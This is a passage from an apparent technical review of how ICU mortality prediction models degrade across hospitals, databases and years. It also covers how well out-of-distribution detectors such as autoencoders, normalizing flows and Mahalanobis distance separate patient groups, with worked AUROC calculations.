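Suppose that 40% of patients at the training hospital are over 70, compared with 55% at a new hospital, and that nothing else differs. Let the model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, be 0.08 for patients aged 70 or under and 0.12 for older ones (lower is better). The overall scores are then:

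Training hospital: 0.60 × 0.08 + 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.096

New hospital: 0.45 × 0.08 + 0.55 × 0.12 = 0.102

The score gets worse by 0.006, which is 15% of the difference between the age groups. Training on younger patients and testing on older ones would give a difference of at least 0.04, assuming that leaving older patients out of training does not improve their score. That split would exaggerate the effect of this change in age mix nearly sevenfold.

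The difference is even larger for detection. A detector given age as an input could perfectly separate the two sides of an age split. Between the two hospitals, a rule that gave everyone over 70 a higher novelty score would reach a detection AUROC of only 57.5%. If one patient is drawn from each hospital, only the new hospital's patient is over 70 in 33% of pairs, and another 49% of pairs are ties, which count half.

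A change in proportions is also easier to correct. The researcher can estimate the score at the new hospital by weighting each older test patient from the training hospital by 0.55/0.40 = 1.375 and each younger one by 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. This doesn't work after an age split because there are no older patients to reweight.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, rely on this kind of overlap to estimate how a model will perform at a new hospital before anyone there knows the outcomes. They trained a model on patients from eICU hospital 208, who are roughly average in age and ethnicity, and chose three other hospitals where the mix of patients differs but no group is completely absent. Hospital 443 tends to have younger patients and more African American patients. Hospital 199 has a typical age profile and more Caucasian patients, and hospital 283 has older patients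 and more whose ethnicity is unknown or "other".

For their analysis of real data, Ulichney and Coston used abnormal results on four laboratory tests as outcomes. The estimated error changed substantially between hospitals for a marker of heart failure and for low blood oxygen, but was more stable for two markers of muscle or heart damage. The error had to be estimated because a patient's result is known only if a clinician ordered the test. Their method corrects for both the patient mix and the choice of whom to test, but it assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics face the same risk in both hospitals. When they broke this assumption in simulations, every estimator they tried, including their own, became increasingly biased. Of the differences between hospitals, statistical methods can therefore handle patient mix best, and this is also the difference that attribute splits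 imitate.

Some moves do replace the whole population, such as taking a model from an adult ICU to a children's hospital, but they are unusual.

### From one hospital to another

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested how well a model trained at one American hospital works at another. They used 1,631 stays from each of the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays, trained a logistic regression on each hospital's data, and tested it on the other nine. Each model had 14 inputs, mostly vital signs and laboratory results from the first 24 hours. They then pooled hospitals into four regions and repeated the test with 5,000 stays from each region.

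The table gives medians, with the middle half of results in brackets. The calibration slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when its predicted risks are too extreme. The last row compares the share of deaths the model missed among African American, Hispanic and Asian patients with the share it missed among all other patients.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the new site | 80.1% (77.8 to 83.2) | 80.4% (79.5 to 81.3) |
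| Change in AUROC, in points | −1.8 (−6.5 to 3.2) | −0.1 (−1.7 to 1.6) |
| Calibration slope at the new site | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.98) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.02) |
| Gap in missed deaths, in points | 9.3 (4.6 to 16.8) | 4.0 (1.8 to 7.4) |

The typical loss when a model moves between hospitals is small, at 1.8 points. This is a reasonable first estimate because each hospital serves as both a training and a test site, so differences in how hard their patients are to predict should roughly cancel out across the pairs. The spread is more worrying, because models lose at least 6.5 points in a quarter of the moves.

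The regional results look much better, but pooling may not be the only reason. The regional models also had three times as much data, and a slope below 1 is a common sign of overfitting to a small sample. Small numbers also affect the last row, since one of the ten hospitals had only 74 patients from the minority groups.

Singh and colleagues also measured how much the data differed between hospitals. Every pair of hospitals differed significantly, but the size of the difference correlated only weakly with the loss of performance, so it is a poor guide to whether a model will fail.

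### Across countries and databases

Losses are larger when the databases come from different countries. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained neural networks on each of the four databases in the earlier table, which together held 311,400 stays, and tested them on the others. The worst drop was 21 points, for a model that predicted kidney injury and was trained on the Amsterdam database and tested on eICU. Models transferred best between MIMIC-IV and eICU, the two American databases.

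They also trained models on three databases together and tested them on the fourth, so the results can be compared with those of models trained on the fourth database itself. The table shows the databases where these target-trained models scored lowest and highest on each task.

| Task | Test database | Trained on the other three | Target-trained | Cost of the shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
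| Death in the ICU | HiRID | 79.1% | 84.2% | 5.1 |
| Death in the ICU | MIMIC-IV | 83.3% | 86.1% | 2.8 |
| Kidney injury | HiRID | 68.3% | 82.6% | 14.3 |
| Kidney injury | AmsterdamUMCdb | 85.6% | 88.5% | 2.9 |

The target-trained model performs better in every row. But in Spathis and Hyland's eICU experiments, a target-trained model had no advantage even at the hospitals that looked most unusual. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest this is because eICU contains so many hospitals that almost any test hospital has a similar one in the training data.

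One of their sepsis models, trained on eICU, scored 74.9% on eICU and 76.9% on MIMIC-IV. Its score did not drop on the new database, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 82.4% there. Pooled models also often overestimated risk at the new site.

Londschien and colleagues used nine databases, with about 400,000 patients from the United States, Europe and China. They set three aside as "truly" OOD: a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, the Chinese children's hospital that Avati and colleagues used, and a hospital in Zigong whose database covers only patients with a suspected infection. They trained on the other six, or on five of them when testing on the sixth.

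Londschien and colleagues measured how different each database was from the rest by counting how many local patients a new model would need to match the one trained elsewhere. For predicting creatinine a day ahead at the children's hospital, it needed fewer than 100. For most of the adult databases, across four prediction tasks, it needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000. Outside data are therefore very useful to an ordinary adult ICU with few records of its own, but of almost no use to a children's hospital. The researchers had classed a database from Salzburg with the ordinary adult ones, but it unexpectedly turned out to be about as dissimilar as the Chicago hospitals.

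They also tried to make models sturdier with anchor regression, which penalises a model for being wrong in different directions at different sites. In its simplest form, it minimises:

Σ_e [ Σ_{i in e} (y_i − ŷ_i)² + (γ − 1) · n_e · r_e² ]

Here e is a database, n_e is its number of observations, r_e is the model's average error there, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. When γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalizes a model that predicts too high in Amsterdam and too low in Boston, even if the two errors cancel out overall.

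In a version based on decision trees, the penalty reduced the squared error for creatinine by about 3% at the children's hospital and about 1% at several other sites. The gains tended to be largest for the most dissimilar databases. This is encouraging because Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five other methods and none helped consistently. However, the best γ was hard to choose in advance, and the usual procedure gave values that were too small for the three unusual databases. Even the 3% gain at the children's hospital was only about as large as the gain from adding a few local patients.

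Londschien and colleagues add that the databases with the largest errors were not always the ones with the largest shift.

### Which information survives the move

Pike's experiment separates information about the patient's condition from information about the hospital's practices. Pike trained models to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of data, using 7,762 MIMIC-III patients from after the hospital changed its record system. The models were tested separately on 21,682 later patients from the same Boston hospital and 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals. Pike began with mostly the latest value of each measurement, then added trends and variability, and finally how often and when staff took the measurements.

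| Inputs | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 84.9% | 79.0% |
| Plus trends and variability | 87.0% | 81.9% |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 87.6% | 81.8% |

Trends helped in both Boston and eICU. Timing and frequency helped in Boston but brought no clear benefit in eICU, and they made predictions slightly worse when each eICU hospital counted equally. A researcher who tested only within the Boston hospital, even on later patients, would have chosen the third model without a clear benefit elsewhere. An attribute split within that hospital would probably favour the third model too, because the same measurement habits apply to patients on both sides.

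In the reverse direction, models trained on eICU benefited from the timing and frequency of measurements when Pike tested them on MIMIC data from Boston, even when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients. Pike's explanation is that a model trained on many hospitals learns which measurement habits mean the same thing everywhere. This is plausible, but eICU and MIMIC also differ in their patients and definitions, so the experiment cannot confirm it.

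### Later years

Testing on later years shows what happens when a hospital keeps using an old model. Public versions of MIMIC hide the dates, so Nestor and colleagues got special permission to use the year of each stay in MIMIC-III. They predicted death in the ICU for 21,877 stays, training on all years up to a given one and testing on the next.

A random forest with one column per code lost up to 29 AUROC points compared with its first test year. The sharp fall came with the new record system in 2008. When experts grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed one column, the largest loss shrank to 6 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the labels on the data, and much less from changes in patients or medicine. An engineer could prevent this failure, but splitting the data by patient or admission attributes would not have revealed it.

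The usual practice of mixing all years before dividing the patients also hid it. The first random forest scored 82% when tested that way but averaged 76% on future years. With grouped codes, the scores were 86% and 85%.

Later work fits this account. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) trained models up to each year and tested them on every later year. AUROC was fairly stable on MIMIC-IV from 2009 to 2020, which excludes the old record system, although the three-year date bands may smooth out brief drops. In an American registry of lung cancer patients, performance jumped in 1988, when the registry introduced new codes for the extent of the disease, and fell sharply around 2003, when those codes disappeared. The drop was smaller for models trained on all the earlier years than for those trained on the latest four, probably because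 they had learned to predict without the new codes. Across the six data sources, mixing all years mostly gave a higher score than any model available at the time could have achieved.

Performance can also drop within months. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* reports that a model trained on COVID-19 patients up to October predicted deaths in November and December less well than estimated by random cross-validation.

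Slower changes mostly affect calibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline. Patients had higher predicted risk but survived more often, so the risk for a given set of inputs must have fallen, which is a concept shift. Withholding patients by age or sex does not reproduce this kind of shift.

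### Models that transferred well

Testing a model at a new hospital does not always reveal a serious drop in performance. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) used 50,106 stays from 46 eICU hospitals. They trained one logistic regression on half of the hospitals and tested it on each of the others. Cross-validation within the training hospitals gave an AUROC of 85.4%. Scores at the new hospitals varied around that figure and were lower on average, but the researchers did not consider the difference a practical problem.

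They then compared this model with purely local ones. At hospital 73, the largest in the test group, the transferred model scored 84.9%. A local model scored 61.4% at first and 79.6% after 2,400 patients. Johnson and colleagues had expected local models to overtake the transferred one given enough data, but this did not happen at any hospital they examined.

Singh and colleagues also studied hospital 73 but got a very different result. A model trained there lost a median of 8.7 points when tested at the other large hospitals. Hospital 73 has an unusually low death rate, so part of that loss may reflect a difference in difficulty. Still, the two results agree with Pike's finding that a model trained at many hospitals transfers better to one hospital than a model trained at one hospital transfers to many.

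The variation between hospitals limits this reassurance. Scores at individual hospitals ranged from 68.8% to 93.3%. Some of this spread is chance, since a hospital with 500 stays and a death rate of 8% has only 40 deaths, which leaves a margin of about 8 points either way. But 68.8% is probably too low for chance alone. Calibration also varied widely. For every 100 deaths the model predicted, individual hospitals had between 56 and 143.

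The hospitals in this test were also more alike than unrelated hospitals would be. All belonged to the same remote-monitoring programme, and the inputs left out treatments, which depend heavily on local habits. The study is good evidence for training on many hospitals, but weaker evidence about how a model built in Boston would perform in Amsterdam.

### Reproducibility and transportability

Clinical epidemiologists call a test on new patients from the training population internal validation, and a test on a different population external validation. *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* gives Justice and colleagues' definitions of reproducibility and transportability. Reproducibility is the ability to predict accurately for new patients from the same population. Transportability is the ability to do so for patients from "a different but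 plausibly related population". *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (2026) equates reproducibility with in-distribution generalisation and transportability with out-of-distribution generalisation.

That paper also lists several kinds of transportability: to another period, another place, other methods of measurement, or another domain, such as a different type of patient. An attribute split tests only transportability to another domain. If a model is trained on men and tested on women in the same hospital, the type of patient changes, but the place and the methods of measurement stay the same.

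Testing a model at a new hospital with very similar patients, as in the first validation sample of Debray and colleagues, measures only reproducibility as *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* defines it. When the patients differ, the difference may explain only part of a drop in performance. Van Calster and colleagues cite an external validation of 104 heart disease models in which the median AUROC fell from 76% to 64%. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the second figure to 68%, so about a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more similar to one another.

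One external test is also weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was 77%, but the expected range for a new group was 63% to 87%. For every 100 deaths the model predicted, a new group might have between 23 and 189 actual deaths. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a model once and for all, and recommend that hospitals test a model locally before using it and monitor it regularly afterwards.

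The test hospital should therefore be chosen based on where people intend to use the model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* gives this advice, but notes that most external validations use whatever data happen to be available. Researchers who train on MIMIC and test on eICU often choose them for the same reason. Testing on eICU suits a model meant for American ICUs, but a hospital in Salzburg would learn much more from testing the model on a few hundred of its own patients.

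## Why detectors separate databases but not patient groups

A detector trained on one intensive care database can identify patients from another almost perfectly, but the same methods mostly fail to identify patients from an age group or sex withheld from training. Changing hospitals may be the larger clinical shift, but anyone who judges a test by model performance would want to see worse predictions on the new database before accepting that. Detectors may instead be picking up differences in how hospitals and researchers prepare the data.

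### What the benchmark compared

The contrast comes mainly from the 2023 benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues. The MIMIC-IV cohort described earlier has 18,180 patients, and the same exclusions left 54,826 in eICU. The mortality models use the first 48 hours of data. In-hospital mortality was 6.8% in eICU and 12.6% in MIMIC-IV.

The researchers trained three kinds of network to predict death. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain stack of layers. A ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and an FT-Transformer uses attention to weigh each column in light of the others. The transformer predicted best on held-out ID patients, with an AUROC of 89.1% on eICU and 80.1% on MIMIC-IV, compared with 85.7% and 75.6% for the MLP. The benchmark includes no mortality results for OOD patients, so it cannot show on its own whether predictions got worse for the groups the detectors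 found.

Seven of the detectors are density-based, meaning that they learn what ID rows look like without using the mortality model. Another 17 are post-hoc, meaning that they compute a novelty score from the outputs or internal activations of a trained mortality model. Each post-hoc detector ran on all three networks, which makes 58 combinations including the density-based detectors. Several of the confidence-based scores are nearly redundant, because with only two outcomes they differ only in how they rescale the same output and so rank patients in nearly the same order.

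### How four detectors score a patient

An autoencoder squeezes a patient's row through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. Training on ID patients fits the network to the regularities in their data, such as how far the highest heart rate usually lies from the mean. The novelty score is the squared error of the rebuilt row:

f(x) = Σ_j (x_j − x̂_j)²

Here x_j is the patient's standardised value in column j and x̂_j is the rebuilt value. If two columns hold 2.0 and −1.0 and the network rebuilds them as 0.8 and −0.2, they add 1.44 + 0.64 = 2.08 to the score.

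A normalizing flow is a network, g, that turns ID rows into values resembling standard normal noise. Every step can be reversed, so the researcher can calculate the probability density of any row:

log p(x) = log φ(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

φ is the standard normal density, and the determinant corrects for how much g stretches or shrinks the space around x. The novelty score is −log p(x). With heart rate as the only column, a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 10, the flow could simply subtract 84 and divide by 10. A patient at 84 would then score 3.2 and a patient at 104 would score 5.2.

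Mahalanobis distance is a post-hoc method. The researcher feeds the training patients through the mortality model and records the activations, h, in its last hidden layer. The score is the distance from a new patient's activations to the nearer of two averages, one for patients who died and one for survivors:

f(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

μ_c is the average for outcome c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Suppose there are two activations with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A patient one unit above average on both scores 1.1. A patient one unit above on one and one unit below on the other scores 10, because that combination is rare in the training data.

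Maximum softmax probability is the simplest of the four. The score is f(x) = 1 − max(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted risk of death, so a patient with a 5% risk scores 0.05 and one with a 50% risk scores 0.5. With two outcomes, it ranks patients exactly as entropy does, so it has the same flaw. A group can look novel just because its patients' predicted risks are closer to 50%.

### The scores

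The table gives detection AUROCs. The last column is the best result among all 58 combinations.

| ID patients → OOD patients | Autoencoder | Flow | Mahalanobis (ResNet) | Confidence (MLP) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Far** | | | | | |
| eICU → MIMIC-IV | 96.5% | 100.0% | 96.9% | 51.2% | 100.0% |
| MIMIC-IV → eICU | 99.8% | 87.4% | 99.7% | 13.4% | 99.8% |
| **Near, eICU** | | | | | |
| Caucasian → other ethnicities | 55.1% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 47.1% | 61.1% |
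| Over 70 → 70 or under | 50.0% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 46.3% | 51.7% |
| Women → men | 51.0% | 48.6% | 50.4% | 52.2% | 55.1% |
| **Near, MIMIC-IV** | | | | | |
| Cardiac vascular unit → other units | 79.4% | 31.8% | 74.0% | 66.0% | 79.7% |
| Same-day surgery → other admissions | 63.1% | 44.0% | 62.2% | 57.2% | 63.3% |
| Over 70 → 70 or under | 56.8% | 51.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% | 57.0% |
| Women → men | 50.2% | 48.2% | 50.6% | 47.1% | 52.1% |

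The autoencoder raised far fewer false alarms when the database changed than when one database was split by care unit or ethnicity. When trained on MIMIC-IV, it could catch 95% of eICU patients while flagging 0.2% of in-distribution patients. To catch 95% of patients from the other care units, it had to flag 73% of the in-distribution cardiac patients. When eICU was split by ethnicity, the false alarm rate was 93%, close to the 95% expected from flagging patients at random.

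The "best" column overstates the performance a hospital could expect, because it shows the detector that scored highest once the results were known. A hospital has to choose a detector before the new patients arrive. If it had chosen the flow because of its eICU scores, the detector would have performed worse than chance on the care units.

Results also depend on which group the detector is trained on, but the benchmark tried both directions only for ethnicity. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on African American patients instead of Caucasian ones, the flow's score fell from 61.1% to 48.3%, and no detector scored above 56.9%. It is unknown whether a detector trained on younger patients would have picked out the elderly.

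### Why confidence rises on unfamiliar patients

The 13.4% in the table means that the MLP treated the two databases differently. In about 87% of pairs, it was more confident about the eICU patient than about the MIMIC-IV patient, even though it was trained on MIMIC-IV. One score based on the ResNet's gradients was as low as 7.5%. Reversing the scores would turn 13.4% into 86.6%, but also the 66.0% for care units into 34.0%, so a hospital could not know in advance whether to reverse them.

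*Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) summarises earlier proofs of why this happens. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Such a network divides all possible rows into regions and computes a linear function within each. If one feature keeps growing, the row eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the log-odds of death rise or fall linearly without limit.

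For example, let the log-odds be −3 + 0.5z, where z is a standardised feature. At z = 2 the risk is 12%. At z = 6 it is 50%, so confidence is lowest and the novelty score is highest. At z = 20, a value no patient should have, the risk is 99.9% and the novelty score is almost zero.

The benchmark's artificial series shows the same pattern. Each column gives the detection AUROC after the researchers multiplied one feature by the factor shown.

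| Detector | eICU ×10 | eICU ×100 | eICU ×1,000 | MIMIC-IV ×10 | MIMIC-IV ×100 | MIMIC-IV ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 80.5% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis (ResNet) | 74.4% | 88.9% | 91.3% | 72.4% | 81.8% | 85.4% |
| Confidence (MLP) | 40.5% | 27.1% | 14.2% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 21.8% |
| Confidence (transformer) | 50.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% | 48.4% | 49.6% | 62.9% |

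The MLP's confidence becomes less reliable as the data become more unrealistic. The transformer avoids the reversal because attention is not piecewise linear, but in a two-dimensional toy example its confidence still grew in some directions away from the training data. The transformer predicted mortality best, but Mahalanobis distance worked better as a detector on the ResNet than on the transformer in both far tests.

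Even good detectors level off at an AUROC of around 90%. One likely reason is that multiplying a zero by any factor still gives zero, so some rows don't change when their values are scaled. If 18% of the scaled rows were unchanged and a detector caught all the others, its AUROC would be 0.82 + 0.18/2 = 0.91, or 91%.

The 2024 paper by Azizmalayeri and colleagues offers a correction. It adds a second term to any novelty score:

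f′(x) = f(x) + λ · ‖max(h(x) − τ, 0)‖

The new term measures how far the activations, h(x), exceed a ceiling, τ, that almost no ID patient reaches. The researchers set τ at 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of activations among ID validation patients, and chose λ so that the two terms have similar average sizes. For a ResNet trained on eICU, the correction raised the confidence score from 13.2% to 93.6% at a factor of 1,000. When they swapped the databases, the correction raised every detector above chance. Calibrating the model barely helped.

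This fixes far detection but is unlikely to help with attribute splits. The extra term is close to zero when a patient's activations stay within the usual range, and a man's activations will nearly always stay within that range in a model trained on women.

### Many small differences

A hypothetical example shows how a detector can score near chance on a real difference and near 100% on an unimportant one. Each patient has 100 independent features, normally distributed with variance 1. Every feature has a mean of 0 in ID patients and 0.3 in new patients. When a new patient is paired with an ID patient, the new patient has the higher value on any single feature 58% of the time.

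A classifier trained on both groups can learn that the new patients are slightly higher on everything, so its best score is the sum of the features. The sum has a mean of 0 for ID patients and 30 for new ones, with a variance of 100 in both groups. The difference between a random new patient and a random ID patient therefore has a mean of 30 and a variance of 200. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution:

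AUROC = Φ(30 / √200) = Φ(2.12) = 98%

A detector has only ID patients to learn from, so it doesn't know in which direction to look. Suppose its score is the squared distance from the ID mean, which is what Mahalanobis distance becomes when features are independent. If a feature has mean δ and variance 1, its square has a mean of 1 + δ² and a variance of 2 + 4δ². Over 100 features, the score has a mean of 100 and a variance of 200 for ID patients, against 109 and 236 for new ones. The total is close to normal, so:

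AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / √436) = Φ(0.43) = 67%

Across 100 features, shifts of 0.3 add up to 30 for the classifier. The detector's score rises only by the sum of their squares, which is 9, and every feature adds noise. With shifts of 1.0 instead, the classifier's result is Φ(100/√200) and the detector's is Φ(100/√800), or Φ(3.5). Both are essentially 100%, although a single feature would still identify the new patient in only 76% of pairs.

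These figures show that a detector can score low on a near-OOD test even when a classifier could easily find the difference, and can score perfectly on a far-OOD test without a large difference in any one measurement. They are not predictions for real data, where columns are correlated and rarely normal.

The benchmark's own columns make this more than a curiosity. The nine shared series produce 378 columns, of which 63 count observations. If those 63 moved by one standard deviation and the other 315 stayed exactly the same, the same calculation gives Φ(63/√1,764), or about 93%. Two hospitals with identical patients could reach that score just by taking readings at different rates. (The counts for overlapping windows are strongly correlated, so the real figure could be quite different.)

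A detector can perform near chance even when its input includes a column that identifies the group. Azizmalayeri and colleagues list sex among their inputs. If they kept that column when they split by sex, it separated men from women perfectly. But men and women would differ by only 1 in that column, while 588 columns of measurements would add noise, so the distance score would reach only Φ(1/√2,352), or 51%.

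### Weighing the explanations

Azizmalayeri and colleagues suspect that near-OOD patients overlap with ID patients, which is plausible for sex and ethnicity. It would also explain why the cardiac unit was the easiest near test, since heart surgery patients have an unusual course. But the overlap remains a guess without a classifier trained on both groups.

Other studies that trained such classifiers have found differences. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) used retinal photographs to simulate changes in patients' sex, ethnicity and other illnesses, and in image quality. A classifier trained on samples from before and after the change was the best at detecting a wide range of shifts, ahead of a test that used only the diagnostic model's outputs.

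That task is easier than flagging individuals, because the classifier judged groups of up to 500 patients at once. Suppose a score picks out the new patient in only 56% of pairs containing one new and one familiar patient. The group averages then differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is about 4.5 standard errors for a group of 500. A hospital could therefore notice that its patients had changed even if it could not identify which ones were new.

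Poor detectors are another possible explanation. The researchers point out that multiplying a feature by 10 creates an obvious difference, so overlap can't explain why the best detector reached only 84% on eICU and 78% on MIMIC-IV. But multiplication leaves some values almost unchanged, which weakens this argument. Medical imaging gives better evidence. In results on tissue slides by Gutbrod and colleagues, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance averaged 58.6% for slides from other scanners, 63.2% for other types of cancer and 90.9% for unrelated cells. A version that combines several layers of the network reached 99.2%, 91.8% and 100% on the same slides, so much of the original gap between near and far came from the detector.

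The stronger version also found other scanners easier to detect than other cancers. If detection measured clinical distance, the order would be the opposite.

A third suggestion is that eICU is hard to split because its many hospitals make the training data diverse. Its near scores were lower than those of MIMIC-IV, and its models were less overconfident. The 2024 paper found a similar pattern with images: models trained on CIFAR-100 were less overconfident than models trained on the narrower CIFAR-10. However, the eICU cohort is also three times as large. Its lower death rate matters too, because a model trained in Boston may predict lower risks for eICU patients, and a low risk counts as high confidence. That alone probably wouldn't produce a score as low as 13%, but it would lower the score.

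The diversity of eICU also makes the far result harder to explain by clinical differences. If about 200 American hospitals cover most of what happens in American intensive care, patients from one more American hospital should not stand out much. But the autoencoder trained on eICU separated the Boston patients with 96.5%, and the flow separated them perfectly. Differences in recording or data preparation are a more natural explanation. The researchers prepared eICU with the code of Sheikhalishahi and colleagues and MIMIC-IV with separate code written for that database, so the rules for cleaning and grouping measurements may differ.

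The question is still open, but two simple experiments would help answer it. The first is to drop the count columns and repeat the far test. The second is to withhold a single eICU hospital and score its patients with a detector trained on the rest. If the detector scored 60% on that hospital and 96.5% on Boston, most of the far result would reflect the change of database. Until then, the conclusion that far detection is "almost resolved" rests on one pair of databases. The benchmark also excludes patients with gaps in their data, which may be where hospitals differ most.

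The best direct evidence on clinical shift is still the database swap by Ulmer and colleagues, in which changing databases did not worsen the mortality model's ranking.

### Detectors that allow for irrelevant differences

If harmless columns mask the important ones, a detector could ignore the harmless ones. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2026) builds a score that does this from a random forest. The forest's rules, such as "age over 70 and lactate below 2", group patients with similar outcomes. The method removes one condition from a rule and checks whether the outcomes in the enlarged group change. If they do, the variable in that condition matters for the prediction and gets a weight, w_s. The score leaves out variables that make little difference.

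For a new patient, x, the method then finds the K training patients who most often fall into the same enlarged groups, and averages the weighted distance to them. In one version:

f(x) = (1/K) · Σ_z Σ_s w_s |x_s − z_s|

The outer sum runs over the chosen training patients, z, and the inner one over the variables that matter, s.

In the constructed example, concentrating the same total squared shift of 9 in ten features moves each by 0.95. Distance over all 100 features still gives 67%, but distance over those ten alone gives about 85%.

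Lu and Ishwaran tested variants of their method on 61 regression datasets with artificial anomalies. The full method had an average rank of 1.84 among five variants. Measuring distance over all variables instead worsened the rank to 3.25, and ordinary nearest neighbours over all variables ranked 4.19. The test favours their approach, though, because they altered only the 10% of features that best predicted the outcome. When they distorted the tails of individual features, several standard detectors did better than their method.

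The researchers also applied the score to 6,142 patients with oesophageal cancer. They withheld from the training data those with advanced tumours who had had at least a given number of lymph nodes removed. The withheld patients looked less unusual as that number rose, which the researchers take as support for more extensive surgery. Some of the fall comes from the study design, because raising the threshold moves patients with the same stage of cancer into the training data, which gives the patients still withheld more close matches there.

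No one has run this method on the eICU and MIMIC-IV tests, and it might not remove the count columns. Pike found that the timing and frequency of measurements slightly improved predictions within the Boston hospital, so a forest trained there could give them some weight. That weighting would be appropriate, because a model that relies on local measurement habits may fail when those habits change.

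Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, ask how unusual an ordinary newcomer looks. They work with tabular foundation models, pre-trained networks that read a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without further training. In their example of an online marketplace, a listing from a new seller in a familiar product category should pass, and only a listing in an unknown category should be flagged. By this standard, a new hospital with the same two outcomes is like a new seller in a familiar category, so flagging all its patients is a mistake.

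Standard detectors mistook known classes from new people or sellers for out-of-distribution data. On one gesture dataset, the model's median confidence was 98% for familiar people making known gestures, 51% for new people making known gestures, and 76% for new gestures. Across six tasks, replacing the familiar people or sellers in the in-distribution (ID) test set with new ones lowered the AUROC of eight detectors by between 5 and 16 points.

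The remedy is to withhold one group of training examples at a time, score it using the rest, and use those scores as the reference for what is normal. Wu and colleagues combine three distances and the model's confidence in this way, and on 14 tables they beat a tuned nearest-neighbour detector by 7.4 points. The reference would carry over well to a mortality model, even though such a model has no unknown classes to detect. A hospital using a model built on eICU could withhold each eICU hospital in turn, then count a Boston patient as novel only if that patient scored as more unusual than patients from a typical withheld hospital.

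Other recent work improves the uncertainty estimate itself. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025) compared an ensemble of transformers with SNGP, one of the methods in BEDS-Bench, for predicting mortality on MIMIC-III. Both had a prediction AUROC of about 85%, but SNGP was better at recognising artificial patients, some made from random noise and others by swapping entries in patients' records. Swapping is a useful test because the entries can be realistic even when their combination isn't. Detecting swapped records is still a different problem from detecting a patient group, since SNGP could not tell women from men in BEDS-Bench.

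### Novelty and prediction errors in three Dutch hospitals

Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, compared novelty scores with a model's performance. They studied 44,837 patients from Amsterdam UMC and two large teaching hospitals, OLVG and Maasstad. The model predicted whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it.

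The team first removed some of the recording differences that could distort a detector's results. They left out measurement counts. Two hospitals reported a heart enzyme in incompatible ways, so they replaced its value with a yes or no for whether staff had measured it. They also log-transformed skewed laboratory values because autoencoders are sensitive to them.

They then trained an autoencoder at each hospital and checked whether different autoencoders scored the same patients as unusual. The Maasstad and OLVG autoencoders' scores for OLVG patients had a correlation of only 0.48, which rose to 0.87 when heart surgery patients were excluded. Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, so much of the disagreement came from a real difference in patients. A patient group missing from the training data can evidently produce a strong signal when its care is distinctive enough.

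Novelty was more weakly linked to performance. As novelty increased among Amsterdam UMC patients, the hospital's own model got worse at ranking them, while the models from elsewhere performed at a lower but fairly steady level. When the heart surgery patients were excluded, all the models performed about equally. Every model got worse only for the most novel 1% of patients, so a warning limited to extreme scores may be more useful than one that covers everyone from a new group.

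The largest error was in calibration. For heart surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC, the OLVG model predicted an average risk of 8.5%, but only 2.2% returned to intensive care or died. Heart surgery accounts for about half of the patients at both hospitals, so this group was not missing from the OLVG data. Dam and colleagues point to differences in surgical technique and local discharge rules, and suggest that the same condition may carry a different risk in each hospital. If so, even a perfect detector of unusual patients could have missed the calibration error.

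## Which splits disturb a model most: patient attributes, treatments, care units or hospitals

The evidence does not support, as a general rule, the near-OOD convention's assumptions that fixed attributes imitate real shifts better than changing ones and that a split inside one hospital is a smaller shift than a change of hospital. Splits by treatment disturb models more than splits by age or diagnosis, though partly because treatment reflects how ill a patient is. By one measure, moving between care units did more harm than moving between hospitals, but the comparison was uneven.

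### Fixed groups, changing groups and new diseases

Near-OOD tests did not always leave out changing attributes. In 2021, Zadorozhny and colleagues recommended trying a detector on three families of near-OOD patients:

- patients outside static criteria, such as an age group or race that the study excluded
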